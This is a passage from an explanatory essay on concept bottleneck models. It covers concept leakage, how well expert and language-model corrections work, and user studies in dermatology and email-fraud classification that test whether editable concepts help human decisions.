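- The CEM's vectors do contain the shape of the unfamiliar feet, and a probe trained on such robots reads it with 99% accuracy. But a probe trained on familiar feet gets only 30–90% right, so a label predictor that has seen only familiar feet can't use it reliably.
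- The probabilistic CBM replaces a corrected concept's representation with a fixed one for "present" or "absent". If the model can't detect a concept, these two are almost the same, so the correction discards image information and adds very little.
- The energy-based CBM uses one description of the image for both concepts and class. Learning the incomplete concepts makes this description worse, and without them the model is 8 points more accurate.

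Corrections did the most damage when the concepts came from an automatic pipeline. With CLIP labels, correcting every concept lowered the plain CBM's accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. The rounding test described earlier caused a similar drop, so the cause was leakage rather than wrong labels.

The result also depends on who makes the corrections. A simulated expert and a language model each judged about 80% of the concepts correctly. The expert's corrections gave the CBM 42% of the benefit of perfect corrections, but the language model's gave only 11%. The language model's errors were concentrated on the robots' knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

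### Good to correct, poor to read

Whether leakage is harmful depends largely on what the concepts are for. If a radiologist wants to tell the model what she sees and get a better diagnosis, Espinosa Zarlenga is right that leakage needn't matter. The best evidence is then an intervention curve with few corrections, realistic mistakes and a black box for comparison. If she wants to know why the model made its diagnosis, a rising curve is weak evidence. It shows that the model would respond to a different concept score, but the original prediction may still have depended mostly on other information. The bypass gap, the masking tests and the signs of the weights are more informative here, and Parisini and colleagues are right to distrust a CEM even when its curve is good.

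Studies with people suggest that correction is less useful in practice than in simulations. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), Furby, Cunnington and colleagues gave a CBM to 12 dermatology doctors and trainees diagnosing skin images and to 104 lay people playing blackjack. Seven of the 12 clinicians changed concepts, making 93 changes in total, 14 of which altered the model's diagnosis. Participants came to agree with the model more, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly, and their trust was sometimes misplaced.

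Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two larger studies, with 705 people in total. In one, people classified emails as fraudulent or legitimate. They were right 76% of the time on their own, 81% when they saw the model's answer, and 83% when they also saw its six concepts. Letting them edit the concepts did not improve accuracy further. Across both studies, the option to edit helped only when people found the task hard, could easily recognise the concepts and used the option.

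Seeing the concepts did help people on emails that the model misclassified. They were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the model's answer. This model was unusually easy to read, with six concepts and a linear label predictor trained on the true labels. A hybrid CBM with 500 unnamed units might not help people in the same way.

Leakage may also become harmful on images unlike the training data. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that corrections can work much less well on such images, but sets this aside as a weakness of neural networks in general. A hospital that buys the model would still have the problem, and would need to redraw the intervention curve using its own patients' images.

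A hybrid model could at least show how much of its prediction comes from outside the named concepts. If its label predictor is linear, designers can add up the contributions of all the unnamed units and show the sum as one extra bar beside the concepts. From a display that reads "veil +0.9, streaks +0.2, other image evidence +2.6", a dermatologist can see that the named concepts account for less than a third of the total.
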